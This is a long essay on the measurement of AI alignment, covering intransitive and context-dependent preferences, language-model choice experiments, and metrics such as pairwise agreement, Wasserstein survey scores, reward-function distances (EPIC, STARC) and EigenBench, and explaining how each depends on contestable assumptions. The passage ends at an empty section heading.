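An AI system can still get an alignment score if its choices form a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. If a person ranks the same three options transitively, the system must disagree with that ranking on at least one of the three pairs. Researchers can count that as a failure of alignment and score the system by the share of pairs on which it agrees with the person. They can't compare the system's utility function with the person's, because no utility function fits cyclic choices. If they use an averaged ranking instead, it may describe preferences that the system doesn't show in any conversation.

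An intransitive judge, which rates A above B, B above C, and C above A, is a faulty measuring instrument. Even if a person's values are consistent and one system is better aligned with them than another, the score can depend on which baseline the developer picked. Better judges and more comparisons can reduce this problem. Meanwhile, developers could report how much the ranking of systems changes with the baseline.

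A cycle in the public's preferences is harder to deal with, because more accurate data would only confirm it. Whichever of the frank, kind and funny replies a system sends, two of the three raters would have preferred one of the others. A score can still measure how well a system fits one person's ranking, or the ranking that a particular voting rule produces. But two developers who chose different rules could rank the same systems differently without either making a mistake.

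## Whether rankings survive a change of context

A person whose choices never form a cycle may still prefer a frank reply to a kind one in one setting and the kind reply in another, which one fixed score per reply can't represent. The preference may change with the other options offered, how a researcher words the question or collects the answer, or facts about the situation and the person judging. Some of these changes are mistakes, but others show good judgement, and a score that ignored those would misrepresent what the person values.

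### The last apple and the useless plan

Amartya Sen describes a dinner guest who would like an apple but takes one from the fruit basket only if there are two, because she doesn't want to deprive someone else of the last one. This violates condition α, since she chooses an apple from the larger menu but turns it down in the smaller one. In another of Sen's examples, which Mamou (2018) recounts in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, the guest picks one of two desserts and leaves the other for her host. She takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but politely takes the small apple when the alternative is the big one. Her choices form a cycle even though there is nothing wrong with them.

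An AI assistant that books medical appointments might reasonably do something similar. It could take a slot for a routine check-up when ten are free, but leave the slot for someone else if only one is left that day.

Adding an option can also change people's choices without giving them a reason to change. In the attraction effect, people choose an option more often when a slightly worse version of it is added. Psychologists have found the effect in choices between gambles, consumer goods and political candidates. In *Ethical choice reversals*, Hao and Lewis (2024) looked for it in moral choices by asking 51 students to choose between rescue plans after a hurricane. In one example, plan A has a 40% chance of saving 25 people and plan B has a 30% chance of saving 33, so the expected numbers of lives saved are almost the same, at 10 and 9.9. The third plan has either a 40% chance of saving 22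 people, which is clearly worse than A but not than B, or a 25% chance of saving 33, which is clearly worse than B but not than A.

Each student saw ten pairs of questions like this, in random order. Most of their choices were consistent, but in roughly 10–20% of pairs a student chose A when the third plan was a worse version of A, and B when it was a worse version of B.

A student who found A and B equally good could choose either without being inconsistent, but would switch away from the plan that the third one resembled as often as towards it. When students switched between A and B, 84% of the switches were towards that plan if the third plan was worse than it in one respect, and 76% if it was worse in both respects. When the third plan was worse than both A and B, the figure was only 33%. Hao and Lewis also found reversals in other dilemmas, such as which prisoner to release. The strength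 of the effect varied, partly because people disagreed about which features were better, and a third option can't act as a decoy for someone who doesn't think it is worse.

The guest's case differs from the students' because taking the last apple has a different result from taking one of two. The diner who ordered steak tartare only when frogs' legs were on the menu took them as evidence about the chef. The third rescue plan doesn't change what the other two would achieve or reveal anything about them, so the students' reversals look like errors.

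Hao and Lewis are more sympathetic to the reversals. In a parallel experiment, 150 students chose among money gambles, and those who reversed more often tended to choose gambles with higher expected winnings. This fits a theory that people use the easy comparison with the third option as a shortcut when the main comparison is hard. The analysis was exploratory, and the same relationship didn't appear in the moral choices, possibly because nearly everyone did well on them. Even if the shortcut is sensible, an assistant that reproduced the reversals would copy how the students coped with a hard calculation rather than their goal of saving lives.

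### Adding a bad investment

Pairwise comparisons alone can't reveal this kind of dependence, so researchers have to add a third option. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) did this with 12 language models and imaginary investments. Each model chose between two portfolios, given the expected return and risk of each, then chose again after the researchers added a third portfolio with a lower return and higher risk than either of the others.

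They call their test independence of irrelevant alternatives, but it is stricter than condition α. It requires the odds between the first two portfolios to stay the same, not just the order. If D is the change in the logarithm of those odds, the score is

2 / (1 + e^|D|),

which equals 1 when the odds don't change and approaches 0 as the change grows. The table converts some of the models' average scores back into odds. The last column shows how often each model's preferences among three portfolios were transitive.

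| Model | Independence score | Equivalent shift in the odds | Transitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.920 | 1.2 times | 99.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.802 | 1.5 times | 98.7% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.503 | 3 times | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 0.301 | 5.6 times | 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.122 | 15 times | 96.8% |

A 15-fold shift in the odds would turn an even split into a preference of about 94% to 6%. But it would turn a 99% preference into one of 99.9%, which hardly affects what the model does. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the models' order of preference is fairly stable but its intensity is not, and that this instability matters in practice only when two options are nearly tied. These results support an ordinal score for each portfolio more than an interval scale based on the odds of choosing it.

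The scores are a poor guide to which model is most consistent. A model that responds strongly to small differences in value has larger gaps in its log odds, so the same disturbance to its underlying values lowers its score more. Gemma 4 responded most strongly and got the lowest score, while Llama 3.1 8B responded most weakly and got the highest. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite also responded strongly but scored well, so strength of response can't fully explain the scores.

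The models also chose between two identical portfolios. Gemma 4, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite put almost all their probability on one of the two labels. This bias costs an investor nothing when the portfolios are identical, but a researcher who saw only the choices might mistake it for a strong preference. Buchanan and Foster removed it from their other tests by presenting the options both ways round and taking the difference. All the models answered in a single word or symbol, without reasoning first, and none of the questions were moral. The results may differ for models that reason first, or for choices between honesty and kindness.

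### Preferences that don't affect effort

Rankings can also depend on how a researcher asks about them. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people's choices between disease-control programmes change when the outcomes are described as deaths instead of lives saved. Hao and Lewis also cite studies in which people's answers to moral dilemmas changed depending on whether they judged the options separately, judged them side by side or had to choose one. Language models seem at least as sensitive, since Wasson and colleagues often changed a model's moral ranking just by swapping the order of two acts.

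Saving 200 of 600 people and letting 400 of them die are the same outcome, so a person who ranks them differently has made a mistake. But it can be hard to tell which answer is mistaken. A researcher can average over several wordings, but the average depends on which wordings the researcher thought of.

With language models, researchers can also compare stated preferences with behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries or adopting different policies. They fitted utilities to the choices, much as Mazeika and colleagues had done, and these correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting.

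The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and translated Chinese texts into English. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For each task, each model wrote one entry for an outcome in the top third of its ranking and another for an outcome in the bottom third. Three AI judges compared the two entries without knowing what the prizes were.

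The entries written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. The preferred outcome made no statistically clear difference in any of the 28 combinations of model and task.

The models could do better work when the prompt called for it. Entries written with a plea for effort won 76.8% of the time, with a clear improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations. Entries written when the prompt called the model "world-class" at the task rather than "skilled" won 61.2% of the time. The models also responded to some consequences. When winning would fund something harmful, their entries beat those written with no stated prize only 40.5% of the time.

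Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices between outcomes aren't evidence that a model will act on those preferences in other settings. This seems right, but it doesn't make the utilities meaningless. A human translator might much prefer one charity to another and still translate equally well for both, out of professional pride or because they don't believe the sponsor will pay. Most users would want an assistant to behave the same way. Zhou and Ackerman also cite Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences predicted which donations they recommended and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

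A developer might measure alignment by comparing a model's fitted utilities with a person's. A close match would be good evidence about the model's answers to similar questions, and perhaps about the advice it gives. The developer would need separate evidence that the match extends to what the model does when nobody is asking it to choose.

### Raters with different users in mind

Raters often rely on information beyond the prompt and response that a reward model gets as input. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan et al., 2023) calls this extra information hidden context.

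Suppose a user asks what a clause in a contract means. Half of the raters imagine the user is a lawyer, and half imagine someone renting their first flat. There are four replies: a technical one, a plain one, a mixed one with a plain summary and then technical detail, and a rambling version of the mixed one.

- Raters who imagine a lawyer rank them technical, mixed, rambling, plain.
- Raters who imagine a tenant rank them plain, mixed, rambling, technical.

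All the raters prefer the mixed reply to the rambling one, but they split evenly over every other pair. If the data contain equal numbers of each comparison, fitted Bradley–Terry scores rank the replies by the share of comparisons they win. The mixed reply wins two thirds, the technical and plain replies win half each, and the rambling reply wins a third. So the reward model puts the mixed reply first and ties the technical and plain ones. No rater has this ranking, because each rater thinks either the technical or the plain reply is the best and the other is the worst.

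The mixed reply may well be the best one to send to a stranger, but the scores don't represent the values of an average rater. They also stop being useful once the user mentions being a lawyer, because the technical reply is then the best, and the pooled data can't show this.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a distribution of utilities for each response instead of one number. The technical reply would get a wide distribution, because some raters find it excellent and others useless, while the mixed reply would get a narrow one. A wide distribution suggests that context may be missing, and a cautious developer can use it to avoid replies that some people would find terrible. *Distributional Preference Learning* leaves open when the estimated distributions are accurate, which matters because indifference and guessing also produce even splits. Another possible approach is to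 fit a mixture of rankings, as Chawla and colleagues later did with language models' choices. A mixture of two rankings would fit these raters exactly. But neither method can identify the missing fact, which is that the raters had different users in mind.

### Writing the context into the options

Once we know the missing fact, we can fix the problem by including it. The developer can add "the user is a lawyer" to the prompt, and the raters' disagreement disappears. Sen's guest becomes consistent if we treat taking the last apple and taking one of two as different options. She prefers taking one of two apples to taking nothing, and prefers taking nothing to taking the last apple.

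Redescribing the options can also remove cycles in preferences. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) discusses John Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because cities bore him, and Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because turning down the mountains to stay in would be cowardly. If we split staying at home into a cowardly and a non-cowardly version, Maurice ranks the non-cowardly version first, then Rome, then mountaineering, and the cowardly version last. We can give these four options the numbers 4, 3, 2 and 1.

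Broome saw that this can go too far. In an example from Filipović, Herb wants only the highest return on his money, but he prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he has odd feelings about particular pairings. We can make Herb consistent too, by treating "Fiat instead of Renault" and "Fiat instead of Volkswagen" as different investments. The same method works for any cycle. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, we write

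(A instead of B) ≻ B ≻ C ≻ (A instead of C),

where ≻ means "is better than", and the cycle is gone. Nobody can now violate transitivity, so finding that a person's preferences are transitive gives us no information about the person.

Numbers assigned this way also stop being useful. Ten options can form 1,023 different menus, which gives 5,120 combinations of an option and a menu that contains it. If each combination counts as a separate option, no option appears in two menus. A choice from one menu then can't help us predict a choice from another, and the utility function is just a list of what the person chose. A developer has the same problem with a reward model. If the description of each reply includes the rater, the date and the reply beside it, almost no description will occur twice, and there will be nothing to learn from.

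In 1996, James Dreier tried to make the transitivity condition rule out some preferences again by asking about imaginary choices. Maurice can never actually choose between mountaineering and "home when the alternative is Rome", because the alternative would then be mountaineering. But he can imagine how he would compare them if cowardice weren't a factor, and Dreier counts his preferences as transitive only if these imagined preferences fit the new ranking.

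Filipović objects that Herb could easily have imagined preferences that fit and still be choosing in a circle. Mamou objects that reasonable people can also fail the test. In Mamou's example, Mauricette makes the same choices as Maurice, but for her the odd pairing is home and Rome, because knowing that she could have stayed at home makes her homesick in Rome. She may still prefer mountaineering to staying at home in every version of the choice, and would then fail Dreier's test. No actual choice can confirm or contradict what people report about impossible ones, which is a further problem for anyone trying to measure preferences.

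### Which differences should count?

Broome proposes treating two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. He calls such a difference a justifier. Alternatively, we can describe outcomes as finely as we like but require people to be indifferent between outcomes that don't differ in a justifier. Either way, preferences can once again violate transitivity. Politeness presumably justifies the guest in treating the last apple differently. But the presence of a worse rescue plan doesn't justify changing one's mind about the other two, and the name of the company that Herb turned down doesn't justify preferring a different share when he cares only about returns.

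The proposal gives sensible results in these cases, but it makes measurement depend on value judgments. A surveyor measuring a steel rod records the temperature because the rod is slightly longer on a hot day, and can confirm that effect by experiment. Someone who follows Broome, however, has to decide whether a consideration is a good reason before deciding whether a person's preferences are consistent. Whether Maurice has a justifier depends on whether staying at home really would be cowardly and whether cowardice makes that outcome worse. Two researchers who disagree about either point could also disagree about whether any ranking fits the same choices.

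Filipović changes the example to show how quickly the judgements get difficult. Suppose Maurice isn't worried about cowardice, but would feel silly if he turned down the mountains and then watched a documentary about them at home. If feeling silly is a justifier, it is hard to explain why Herb's feelings about Fiat aren't. If it isn't, Maurice can fairly ask why he should ignore something that will affect his evening.

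Mamou would leave this to the person choosing. Mamou thinks decision theory already assumes that the description of a choice includes everything relevant to the person, and that a separate theory should work out what is relevant. This respects people's own values, but Filipović points out that it allows Herb's preferences again, since the pairings matter a great deal to Herb. Filipović would rather describe options less finely and accept that rationality requires transitivity only in some domains. A developer could follow this advice by reporting a score only for the kinds of choice in which ordinary descriptions produce a stable ranking.

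Researchers can also limit redescription by testing predictions. A researcher could decide in advance which features to include, fit a ranking to some of the choices and test it on the rest. The feature "the last one" would probably pass, because the same guest is likely to leave the last slice of cake and the last free chair. "Fiat instead of Volkswagen" would fail if it didn't help predict anything else Herb does. This makes the conditions testable again without anyone having to judge which reasons are good.

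But the feature "resembles a worse option on the list" would probably pass too, because the attraction effect is fairly regular. A researcher who wants to predict what people will choose should include it, though almost everyone would want to leave it out of an assistant that chooses rescue plans on people's behalf. The choice data can't justify leaving it out, so the developer has to judge that the effect is a mistake and that politeness isn't, and the resulting score depends on that judgement.

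## From a ranking of outcomes to a degree of alignment

Suppose we can assign every outcome a number on an interval scale according to one person's values. To turn those numbers into a degree of alignment for a system, we still have to decide whose values count, which situations to test, and how to compare the system's behavior with those values.

### Whose values, and in which situations

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) treats alignment as a relation between a system and its principals. In economics, a principal is someone on whose behalf another person acts. LaCroix extends the term to the companies that build AI systems, their users and the people the systems affect. A loan-screening program, for example, might be well aligned with the bank but badly aligned with the applicants. LaCroix would ask whether it is "aligned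 enough, for whom, and at what cost", and thinks alignment is a problem of governance as well as engineering.

We can measure alignment even though it is relative to a principal, just as we can measure the speed of a passenger walking through a moving train relative to either the carriage or the track. An alignment score without a specified principal is incomplete, like a speed without a reference point.

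The choice of test situations matters just as much. Suppose one assistant acts as its principal would want in 99% of everyday requests and 50% of emergencies, while a more careful assistant does so in 97% and 90%. If emergencies make up 1% of the test, the careful assistant scores 96.9% and the other 98.5%. If they make up 10%, the careful assistant scores 96.3% and the other 94.1%. They score equally when about one request in 21 is an emergency. A developer could match the frequencies of real use or include extra emergencies because they matter more, and the ranking would partly depend on that choice.

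### Agreement and margin

The main rules of comparison need different amounts of information about the principal's values.

| Rule | What we compute | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise agreement | Share of pairs that the system ranks as the principal does | An order for each pair |
| Margin | Average gap between the system's scores for preferred and rejected responses | An order for each pair, and one unit for all the systems' scores |
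| Answer distance | How far the system's survey answers are from people's | The spacing between the possible answers |
| Expected loss | Average value lost through the system's choices | An interval scale with one unit for all situations |
| Reward distance | How much two reward functions disagree, ignoring unit and zero | A reward function for the principal and another for the system |

Li (2026), in *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable*, defines pairwise agreement as

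A = P( S(x, y⁺) > S(x, y⁻) ).

Here x is a prompt, y⁺ the response the principal prefers, y⁻ the one they reject, and S any score the system gives to responses. We draw the pairs at random from a stated collection. If a system ranks 720 of 1,000 pairs correctly, we estimate A at 0.72, and a standard bound puts the true value between about 0.68 and 0.76 with at least 95% confidence.

Any rescaling of S that keeps the order leaves A unchanged, so only the order of its values matters. But A is only a share of the pairs in that collection, and as Li notes, pairs about mathematics and pairs about safety define different targets. The rule also counts every pair equally, so a system that gets 99 trivial pairs right and ranks "wait and see" above "call an ambulance" scores 99%.

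The margin is the average of S(x, y⁺) − S(x, y⁻). Adding a constant to S doesn't affect it, but multiplying S by ten makes it ten times larger, so we can't compare two systems whose scores have different units. Log probabilities provide a common unit. A margin of log 2 on one pair means that the system gives the preferred response twice the probability of the rejected one. One extreme pair can still determine which system has the higher average. A system with a margin of 20 on one pair and −1 on nine others averages 1.1, while one with 1 on nine pairs and −1 on the tenth averages 0.8. The margin also leaves out how much the principal cares about each choice, because it measures only how strongly the system favours a response.

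### The spacing between survey answers

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, compared language models' opinions with answers to the World Values Survey, which asks people in dozens of countries about politics, religion and ethics. Each model stated a percentage for every possible answer to 144 questions. For a question with N options, the score is

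1 − WD / (N − 1).

WD is the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one set of percentages into the other, where work is the share of answers moved times how many options over they move. GPT-5 had the highest average score across countries, at 0.862. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.897 for the United States and 0.786 for Egypt. GPT-5's score for China rose from 0.835 to 0.895 when the prompt told it to answer as someone from that country.

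Dividing by N − 1 treats the options as evenly spaced. Suppose a question has four options and everybody chooses option 2. System A chooses option 2 half the time and option 4 half the time. System B chooses option 1 nine times in ten and option 2 otherwise. With even spacing, B is closer to the human answers. If we place the options at 0, 2, 3 and 4 instead, and divide by the new range of 4, A is closer.

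| System | Distance, even spacing | Score | Distance, options at 0, 2, 3 and 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 | 0.55 |

A much smaller change would be enough for A to overtake B. If the other gaps stay equal, the gap between options 1 and 2 only has to be about 11% wider than the rest. If the options were "never", "rarely", "often" and "always" acceptable, many people would think the step from "never" to "rarely" was at least that much bigger than the others. The survey recorded which option people chose but not the distances between options, so the ranking of A and B depends on the distances assumed by whoever wrote the formula.

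Some comparisons don't depend on the spacing. At each boundary between neighbouring options, we can take the absolute difference between the share of the system's answers below it and the share of people's. The distance is the sum of these differences, each multiplied by the gap between the two options. So if one system's difference is no larger than another's at every boundary, it is at least as close to people under any spacing. In the example, A's differences are 0, 0.5 and 0.5 and B's are 0.9, 0 and 0. A is closer at the first boundary and B at the other two, so which is closer overall depends on the spacing.

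### What the system's choices cost

If we know the principal's utility function u, we can compute the expected loss, which is the average over situations of

u(best available outcome) − u(outcome of the system's choice).

Adding a constant to u leaves every system's loss unchanged, and changing its unit multiplies every loss by the same factor. Zero loss therefore has a fixed meaning, and if one system loses twice as much as another, it still does after any permitted rescaling. So an interval scale for outcomes gives a ratio scale for losses. The arbitrary constant that a reward model can add for each prompt also cancels, but the unit must be the same for every prompt.

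Averaging is also easier to justify for expected loss than for most formulas. Suppose u comes from the principal's choices among gambles, and the test situations occur as often as they would in real use. Choosing a system is then choosing a gamble, and a principal who satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms would choose the system with the lowest expected loss. This is probably the strongest case for a single number, but the number measures how well the principal would do by using the system. It reflects competence as well as aims, and it ignores dispositions that never affect what the system does.

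We could divide the loss by the gap between the best and worst outcomes to get a score between 0 and 1. The score would then depend on the worst outcome we list. A loss of 10 scores 0.2 if the gap is 50, but 0.1 if somebody thinks of a worse outcome that widens the gap to 100.

Barez and Torr (2023), in *Measuring Value Alignment*, propose a "degree of alignment" for a norm, a rule that governs a system's behaviour. They list all the sequences of states that the norm allows and record how much better or worse each step makes things for a given value. They then average these changes over the steps in each sequence, and average the results over all the sequences. In their example, a car that always drives slowly stays safe and scores 0 for safety. Driving fast can lead from a safe state to an unsafe one, a change of −0.2, and then to an accident, a change of −0.4. The norm that allows this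 scores about −0.22.

Averaging over steps makes a crash look nearly harmless if it follows a long drive. A drive with only those two steps averages −0.3, but the average is −0.006 if 98 uneventful steps come first. Barez and Torr acknowledge that preferences may not add up across steps, and that they treat all sequences as equally likely for simplicity. Summing the changes instead would remove the effect of length, but not the other assumptions.

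### Distances between reward functions

If the principal's goal and the system's goal are both reward functions, we can compare them directly instead of watching the system's behaviour. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a user prefers state A to B and B to C, while the system has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. While A is reachable, the system goes there, as the user wants. If A becomes unreachable, the system goes to C, the user's least favourite state.

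Subtracting one reward function from the other doesn't measure how closely they align, because the unit of reward is arbitrary. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 gives a function that is numerically far from the original, even though it ranks behaviour the same way. A reward function with very small values is numerically close to its negative, but the two rank behaviour in opposite orders.

Gleave and colleagues' distance, EPIC, first removes differences due to shaping. Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state and γ the discount factor. It works like a deposit, paid on entering a state and taken back on leaving, so it doesn't change which behaviour is best. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen collection of steps, and the distance is

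√((1 − ρ) / 2).

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. If the user values A, B and C at 2, 1 and 0, the system values them at 2, 0 and 1, and we weight all steps equally, then ρ and the distance are both 0.5. No test in which A was available would have revealed this difference.

EPIC also gives an upper limit on how much the user can lose if the system pursues its own reward perfectly, provided the chosen steps cover those the best policies would take. But Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) point out in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* that covering many steps can mean evaluating a learned reward on steps unlike any in its training data, where its values are inaccurate.

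*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of distances that have stronger guarantees and also account for how likely each action is to lead to each state. A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way. It also gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss, measured as a share of the range between the best and worst policies. In a test on 49,152 pairs of reward functions, a STARC distance correlated with actual loss at 0.856, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

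Skalse and colleagues prove that any two distances with both guarantees agree to within constant factors, and call this essentially a complete answer to how we should measure the difference between rewards. But the result doesn't always determine which of two systems is closer to the user's reward. One distance might put system A at 0.10 from that reward and system B at 0.15, while another puts A at 0.20 and B at 0.15. The two distances agree to within a factor of two but order the systems differently. The theory fixes what zero means and supports comparisons between systems whose distances from the user's reward are very different, but it doesn't fix the order of systems whose distances are similar.

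Estimates can also be well above zero when the true distance is 0, as it is between a reward and a shaped version of it. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated that distance at 0.90. They estimated 1.71 for the opposite reward, and all four test rewards were in the expected order.

It is also hard to know which reward function to attribute to a language model. Zhou and Ackerman fitted utilities to models' choices. These utilities predicted other choices well but had no clear effect on the quality of the models' work. The distance between those utilities and a person's would mostly reflect how the model answers questions about preferences.

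### Adding up honesty and caution

Many alignment scores average several qualities. Suppose one system scores 0.9 for honesty and 0.5 for caution, and another scores 0.68 for both. The first ranks higher by the arithmetic mean, 0.70 to 0.68, but lower by the geometric mean (the square root of the product), 0.67 to 0.68.

The two means also respond differently to rescaling. Halving all the honesty scores reverses the order on the arithmetic mean, to 0.475 against 0.51, but can't change it on the geometric mean. Adding 1 to every score reverses the order on the geometric mean but not on the arithmetic one. The arithmetic mean therefore needs units that match across qualities, and the geometric mean needs a real zero for each. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) object in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* that weighted totals can let a high score on one dimension mask a critical violation on another.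 The geometric mean is less prone to this, though only a score near zero lowers it drastically.

Additive conjoint measurement, which builds units from rankings of combinations, can test whether two qualities can be added at all. We ask the principal to rank systems with various levels of honesty and caution. Then we look for functions f and g such that a system ranks at least as high as another exactly when its f(honesty) + g(caution) is at least as large. As before, the order of two honesty levels must not depend on the level of caution, or vice versa. Such functions also require double cancellation. For any honesty levels a, b and c and caution levels x, y and z:

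if (a, y) ≽ (b, x) and (b, z) ≽ (c, y), then (a, z) ≽ (c, x),

where ≽ means "at least as good as". If f and g exist, the two premises become

f(a) + g(y) ≥ f(b) + g(x) and f(b) + g(z) ≥ f(c) + g(y).

Adding them and cancelling f(b) and g(y), which appear on both sides, leaves f(a) + g(z) ≥ f(c) + g(x), which is the conclusion.

Suppose a principal prefers low honesty with medium caution to medium honesty with low caution, and medium honesty with high caution to high honesty with medium caution. Double cancellation then requires them to rank low honesty with high caution at least as high as high honesty with low caution. But they may well think a very careful liar is worse than a reckless truth-teller, in which case no rescaling of honesty and caution will make the totals match their ranking.

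If the ranking passes, and some technical conditions hold, f and g are interval scales with a shared unit. This wouldn't justify averaging the raw scores, because a ranking by geometric mean also passes, since the logarithm of a product is a sum. We use the method to space the levels of each quality before adding, and that spacing determines whether (0.9, 0.5) ranks above (0.68, 0.68).

### Can we lay systems end to end?

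Conjoint measurement gives alignment a unit but no zero, so it can't show that one system is twice as aligned as another. We can say that one rod is twice as long as another because we can lay rods end to end. Jacob Nebel, one of the philosophers who defended comparability, examined the same problem for well-being in *The Sum of Well-Being* (2023). Utilitarians want to add up well-being, and to do that we need a way of joining the things that have it that behaves like laying rods end to end. Nebel considers joining stretches of one life and joining the lives of different people, among other proposals.

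For an AI system, the counterpart of joining stretches of a life is joining records of its work. Joining two records that each have 90% good responses gives a longer record that still has 90% good responses, so the percentage doesn't add the way lengths do when rods are laid end to end. In this respect alignment is like temperature, since mixing two buckets of water at 20 degrees gives water at 20 degrees. The number of bad responses does add, but it also doubles when a system does twice as much work and makes mistakes at the same rate, so it measures harm done rather than alignment.

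We could also join two different systems by having one check the other's work. Replacing one of two joined rods with a longer one always lengthens the whole, but replacing the checker with a more honest one might make the pair worse if the new checker is also easier to fool.

A more promising operation is to send each request at random to one of two systems. This blends the systems instead of adding them, as a lottery blends outcomes. If a principal's ranking of all such blends satisfied the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, it would give an interval scale of alignment. One of these axioms, independence, would require that A is at least as well aligned as B exactly when an even blend of A and C is at least as well aligned as an even blend of B and C. Anyone who judges systems by their worst response would violate this axiom. If C's worst response is worse than any from A or B, they would rank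 the two blends equally even if A is better than B.

### Reward models that overrule everyone

A reward model trained on many people's comparisons averages across people as well as qualities. Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that such a model may fail to reflect even a preference that everyone shares. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains why. It treats written principles, such as helpfulness and honesty, as the voters.

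In Ge and colleagues' example, each response has two numerical features, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. One voter likes both features equally. The other dislikes the first feature and ignores the second. Three responses have features (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0), and the voters rank them in opposite orders. If the voter who likes both features counts for more, the best-fitting reward has equal gaps between neighbouring responses, which requires putting all the weight on the first feature.

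Now take a fourth response with features (−0.01, 0.02). Both voters slightly prefer it to (0, 0). The voter who likes both features gains 0.02 from the second and loses 0.01 from the first, and the other voter gains from the drop in the first. But the reward ranks it lower than (0, 0) because its first feature is smaller. Adding near-copies of the original responses, such as this one, to the training data barely changes the fit, because the large disagreements dominate it.

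Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the problem can still occur with more flexible models, namely polynomials of any fixed degree and simple neural networks of limited size. For weighted sums, they rule it out in an idealised case where the comparisons are equally long and point evenly in all directions, which suggests that developers could reduce the problem by choosing comparisons more carefully.

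Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, instead add a separate correction to each response's reward, just large enough for the rewards to respect every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as cycles allow. The size of the corrections shows how far the features fall short of expressing people's preferences. A new response has no correction, so only the weighted sum can be used to score it. On real preference data, a version that also penalises the weighted sum's own mistakes had 16% fewer violations than standard training.

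These theorems show that reversals can happen, not that they are common. In Ge and colleagues' example, the two responses are almost identical. But if a developer scores systems with such a reward model, a system could improve according to every principle and still get a lower score.

### EigenBench

*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) is a direct attempt to measure alignment with a stated set of values. In it, language models judge one another's responses by a written "constitution", a list of criteria for a trait such as universal kindness. The models being judged don't see the constitution, and the judges don't know which model wrote which response. Each judge sees a pair of responses in both orders, and contradictory verdicts count as a tie.

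From these verdicts, they estimate how often judge i would pick model j's response as the best, and call this Tᵢⱼ. The scores t then satisfy

tⱼ = Σᵢ tᵢTᵢⱼ,

so each judge's opinion counts in proportion to the judge's own score. This assumes that kinder models are better judges of kindness. Chang and colleagues concede that the assumption may fail for other traits, such as plain speaking. They convert the scores to a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players, 1500 + 400 log₁₀(Ntⱼ), where N is the number of models.

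As a check, the method was applied to graduate-level science questions without giving the judges the answers. It ranked 15 models in an order close to their order by accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.77. This is good evidence that models can recognise correct science, but weaker evidence that they can recognise kindness, because being kind may not help a model judge kindness in the way that knowing the answer clearly helps it judge science. More relevantly, the models' judgements of kindness differed from people's about as much as people's judgements differed from one another's.

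The kindness scores depend on where the test situations come from.

| Source of the situations | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 4 Sonnet | GPT 4.1 | Grok 4 | DeepSeek v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit questions | 1567 | 1530 | 1478 | 1468 | 1419 |
| AI risk dilemmas | 1543 | 1538 | 1433 | 1493 | 1468 |
| Requests to assistants | 1568 | 1460 | 1403 | 1559 | 1448 |

Gemini comes first every time, but GPT 4.1 falls from third to last and Grok 4 rises from fourth to second. The ranking also depends on which other models are in the test. In a group of four, Grok 4 led GPT 4.1 by 1501 to 1482, but after two Claude models were added, GPT 4.1 led by 1487 to 1478. These gaps are small, and rewording a constitution for conservatism shifted scores by a similar amount, so the swap may be partly noise. But a model's kindness to users presumably doesn't change when another model is added to the test.

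On this scale, a difference of 100 points always means 1.78 times as much trust from the judges, so trust within a given group is measured on a ratio scale. But nothing in the method shows that 1.78 times the trust means 1.78 times the kindness, or even that equal gaps in points are equal gaps in kindness. The scores support an ordinal scale of kindness for a stated constitution, group of models and set of situations. Only the larger gaps are likely to remain if any of these changes.

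In the talk *Measuring AI Values*, Levine (2026), one of EigenBench's creators, calls it a category error to collapse many-dimensional values into a weighted sum. EigenBench itself averages over criteria, situations and judges. But it fits several numbers per model before averaging, so its users could report those too.

### A laboratory's audit

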